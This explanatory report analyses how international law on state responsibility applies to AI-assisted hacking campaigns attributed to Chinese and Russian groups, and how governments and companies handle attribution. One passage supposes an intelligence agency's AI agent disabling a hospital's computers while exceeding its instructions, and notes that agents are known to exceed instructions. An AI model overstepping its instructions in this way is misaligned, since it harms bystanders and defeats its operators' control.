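Chatham House reports that most states with a published position, as well as the EU and the African Union, regard the duty concerning territory, known as due diligence, as binding law. The US, the UK, Canada, Israel and New Zealand disagree. States also have not settled whether the duty applies only when a government knows about the hackers or also when it had reason to know.

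#### When a state is responsible

A state is legally responsible for an operation only if the law treats it as the state's own conduct and it broke an international obligation. The usual guide to the first condition is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Four of the articles are especially relevant to hacking.

| Article | A state is responsible for | What would have to be true of GTG-1002 |
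|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its own organs | The operators belonged to a Chinese agency or military unit |
| 5 | Bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority | Chinese law had given the operators' employer such a role |
| 8 | People acting on its instructions or under its direction or control | An agency had ordered or directed the intrusions |
| 11 | Conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own | China had accepted the campaign as its own |

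Article 8 is the hardest to apply to contractors. The International Court of Justice requires a state to have "effective control", and paying a group or suggesting targets to it is not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups.

Anthropic calls GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", a term that does not correspond to any of these articles. Regular office hours and targets that interest the Ministry of State Security would fit either a government unit, whose conduct is attributed to China under Article 4, or a private company that steals data and then looks for a government buyer. In the second case, China might not be responsible for the break-ins, even if one of its agencies later bought the data.

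#### Spying, stealing and breaking things

Even if China directed GTG-1002, a lawyer would need to identify a rule of international law that China broke. Almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law, but no treaty generally forbids peacetime espionage between states. Governments disagree about whether secretly entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. France has said it can, while Britain has said it sees no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace that would prohibit it.

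The rule against intervention is less disputed but narrower. It forbids one state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as how to run its elections. Secretly reading a ministry's email does not normally count as coercion. The prohibition on the use of force has an even higher threshold, which lawyers usually associate with effects like those of a physical attack.

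Whether a hack breaches international law therefore depends heavily on whether it causes damage. A hacker who wipes a hospital's records is much more likely to put a state in breach than one who copies them, even if both use the same password and the same flaw. Copying a large amount of data does not remove this difference. The theft of 300,000 identity records may do more harm than the deletion of a few files, yet be easier to defend as ordinary espionage.

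Governments have had reason to leave the law this way, since a rule that protected their own data would also limit what their spies could take from others. Lawfare argues that AI is making this position harder to sustain, because states are coming to treat training data and model parameters as national security assets and so have more to gain from legal protection against theft.

### Applying the rules to two cases

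#### GTG-1002

The part of the GTG-1002 campaign that Anthropic describes was espionage. Creating a hidden account changed one victim's system, but the report does not describe the group destroying data or disrupting a service.

On these facts, the victims' governments could most plausibly argue that China had violated their sovereignty. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on which view of sovereignty one accepts. The governments would also need evidence of who gave the orders, which Anthropic has not published. The legal case would become much stronger if the group later used its lasting access to shut down a chemical plant.

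#### GTG-20006

Attribution would be simpler for GTG-20006 if its operators worked for the SVR. An intelligence agency is an organ of the state, so Russia would be responsible for what SVR officers did even without proof of a specific order. But it is not known whether the operator who used the name JackPoterz is an officer or a contractor.

Much of the operation took place within a war. The law of armed conflict allows a state to gather information about its enemy, so stealing Ukrainian drone designs would probably not break it. The group's other targets included a Southeast Asian government body that deals with maritime shipping and the North African authority that lost the identity records. The peacetime rules apply to those countries unless they are parties to the war.

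GTG-20006 also interfered with systems more than GTG-1002 is known to have. Anthropic says that besides redirecting hotel guests' traffic, it used malware designed to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates. A government that regards the loss of a computer's normal functions as a violation of sovereignty could object to this even if it accepts ordinary spying. The effects were far short of what most states would call force.

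#### What a victim could do in response

The classification affects which responses are lawful. If another state has broken international law, the victim may take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the servers used in the attack. The victim of an operation that was only unfriendly may respond only in ways that are already lawful, such as expelling diplomats and prosecuting the hackers. Countermeasures are peacetime measures, so in the GTG-20006 case they would matter more to countries outside the war than to Ukraine.

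Chatham House found that no state had explicitly tied a public attribution of a cyber operation to a violation of international law. Some governments avoid doing so because they fear retaliation or lack evidence they can reveal, and some because they hack too and want to keep the rules vague.

### Whether AI changes the legal answer

AI probably changes very little about state responsibility in the reported cases. Claude is legally a tool, and people chose GTG-1002's targets and approved its main steps. A government that ordered those attacks could not avoid responsibility on the grounds that software issued the commands.

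Many participants in the November 2025 workshop thought the same about military operations in general. They expected AI to change the scale of cyber operations and how hard they are to detect, but not the kinds of effects they have, and concluded that existing law was mostly sufficient. Others thought AI was developing too quickly to be sure of this, and that there might soon be more attacks than states could handle.

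An agent that caused harm its operators had not intended would be a harder case. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates the question of whether such harm would have happened without the state's conduct from the question of whether it was a direct and foreseeable enough result to justify holding the state responsible.

Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to copy a health ministry's files, and the agent disables a hospital's computers while trying to get in. The harm would not have happened if the agency had not launched the agent. Whether the harm was foreseeable would depend on how the agency had tested the agent and what limits it had set. Agencies will find it increasingly difficult to claim they could not have foreseen such harm, because developers have published many examples of agents making things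 up or exceeding their instructions.

AI could have a larger effect on proving state control. Chatham House notes that the tests for such control were developed when proxies mostly depended on states for weapons, whereas hackers can now buy what they need cheaply. With AI agents, a small group that would once have needed an agency's tools and specialists may need only a customer for what it steals, and buying stolen data does not amount to effective control of the group. Governments could therefore benefit from more hacking for which they are not legally responsible.

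The duty of due diligence fills some of this gap, because it does not require proof that the state gave orders. Even if the operators of GTG-10007 had no government client, China might still be expected to act once it knew about them. The duty also applies to the country where a model runs. If GTG-1002's requests went to servers in the United States, the hackers were using American territory too, although the US government presumably did not know until Anthropic told it.

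### How governments responded

China rejected Anthropic's first accusation the day after the company made it. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report, but criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

The complaint about evidence had some merit, but China responds to governments' accusations in much the same way. In August 2025 intelligence agencies from several countries accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of a worldwide campaign and named three entities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusation disinformation with a political agenda in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025). The ministry used almost the same words in December, after Britain imposed sanctions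 on two China-based companies over cyberattacks. Its denials therefore don't help much in judging whether a particular accusation is true.

China also accuses other countries of hacking. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association published two cases of alleged American hacking carried out through countries including Germany and Singapore. It also said that foreign state-level groups had attacked important Chinese organisations more than 600 times in 2024. China's foreign ministry endorsed the findings the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025).

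#### Endorsements and sanctions

A government that endorses a company's attribution puts its own reputation behind the claim. The clearest official response to the GTG-1002 report was the congressional hearing of 17 December 2025. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* says the hearing discussed the campaign in depth. A hearing lets a company present its findings publicly and lets legislators question it, but it does not commit the US government to the company's conclusion.

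Britain's sanctions came less than four weeks after Anthropic's report, but the timing alone is no reason to count them as an endorsement of it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the allegations as cyberattacks on the UK and its allies and support for state-linked operations. The summary does not mention Anthropic or AI.

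Governments have also made their own accusations about AI-assisted attacks. In August 2026 Taiwan reported a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack on its own systems, and suspected entities linked to China. Its statement did not depend on a model developer's account records. According to Just Security, the Israeli AI company Dream concluded that agents running on open-source software had surveyed government systems and taken data, then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

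La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American commercial models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness alone would suggest at most that China had failed to stop the companies, not that it had directed them and was therefore responsible for their conduct under Article 8. China called the accusations unfounded.

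### Why the named states are mostly rivals of the United States

The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea appear most often in developers' hacking reports. All four run large hacking operations, so a neutral report would include them, and probably others too. Google reported in January 2025 that hacking groups from more than 20 countries were using Gemini, but it published the number of groups for only these four, leaving at least 17 countries without a count.

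Regional bans are one possible explanation, but they account for little in the published hacking cases, because breaking into a company's network without permission would be misuse wherever the user lived. More importantly, the bans prevent Chinese agencies from becoming authorised customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese agency breaks the rules just by opening an account.

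American agencies can, and this probably explains much more. If an NSA employee uses Claude to map a foreign ministry's network under an agreement with Anthropic, the company has no reason to call it misuse. A Chinese hacker who asks for the same thing would be breaking Anthropic's terms and would appear in a threat report, even though the two uses might be technically identical and the ministry would object to both.

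Secrecy has a similar effect. A developer's misuse team may not be able to see what happens on a classified government network, and staff who can see it would not be free to publish what they know. An American agency with approved access would also have little reason to use an ordinary account that the misuse team monitors.

Western governments may also use different methods. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) argues that fast, large-scale AI hacking suits attackers who care more about reaching many targets than about staying hidden, and that Western governments will probably keep to slower, quieter methods. That would make Western operations harder for victims to notice. It is less convincing as an explanation for why they are absent from AI developers' account records, where even a cautious hacker's requests for translations or code would be visible.

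Finally, companies choose what to publish. An American company can expect praise from its government for exposing Chinese hackers, but might lose contracts or face legal trouble for exposing an allied intelligence service. None of the companies has said that it withheld such a case. Permitted and classified use can explain only the absence of governments that have agreements with developers, and the countries missing from Google's counts probably don't all have them. Some of their groups may have used Gemini too little to be worth describing.

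Developers could test this explanation by publishing the number of state-linked operations they find from each country, including operations their reports do not describe. A smaller step would be to state whether they apply the same rules to friendly governments that use ordinary accounts. Without that information, readers cannot use the reports to compare how much each country uses AI for hacking. The imbalance is no reason to doubt an individual case, since the strength of the evidence about GTG-20006's servers does not depend on whether the NSA does similar things.

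### Should companies accuse states?

Chatham House distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution traces an operation to its source, political attribution is a government's public accusation, and legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law. Companies can do technical attribution as well as many governments can. However, when a company calls a group "state-sponsored", readers may take this for political attribution.

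The main argument for letting companies make such statements is that they may be the only ones who can. An AI developer has the hackers' prompts, and a government that learns about the case may stay silent to protect a source or a trade negotiation. Naming a state also helps possible victims. A Ukrainian drone company that reads about Russian spies has more reason to check its systems than one that reads about an unidentified group. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services and hopes its reports will give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats.

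A company's accusation also has fewer formal consequences than a government's. It cannot start a legal dispute or justify countermeasures by itself, so governments have time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to support it.

Critics can reply that companies face too few consequences for being wrong. A government that falsely accuses another may damage its alliances and invite retaliation, while a company might only have to correct a web page. Companies also have their own interests. Anthropic accuses China of using Claude to hack foreign organisations, but reportedly helps the NSA prepare to use Claude for similar purposes. The accusation may still be true, but people outside the United States have good reason to want evidence for it.

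Most of the benefits do not require a company to claim to know who ordered an operation, because defenders can use its indicators, methods and likely targets without knowing that. A company could publish those details, say which known group the evidence points to and explain why, and leave the group's relationship with a government to those who have evidence of it. Anthropic's account of GTG-10007 comes close to this, because it describes the operators' language, probable location and interests without naming a sponsor. But Anthropic's November 2025 report named a state without giving reasons, as The Record noted.

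#### From accusing hackers to attacking them

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted American companies can carry out approved cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. The operations must not be likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to a use of force. Just Security notes that the memorandum does not exclude the use of AI agents.

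The programme could reach some state hackers, although it is not meant for them. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction, and it presumes that a group is a permissible target unless intelligence agencies can clearly show a connection to a government. A contractor that steals both for a ministry and for itself might not count as "wholly operated" under a government's direction, yet its work for the ministry could still be an act of the state under Article 8.

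An American company might therefore disrupt another government's intelligence operation while attacking what it believed to be a criminal group. Because the company would be acting under US government control, the other government could hold the United States responsible by the same rules that apply to Chinese contractors.
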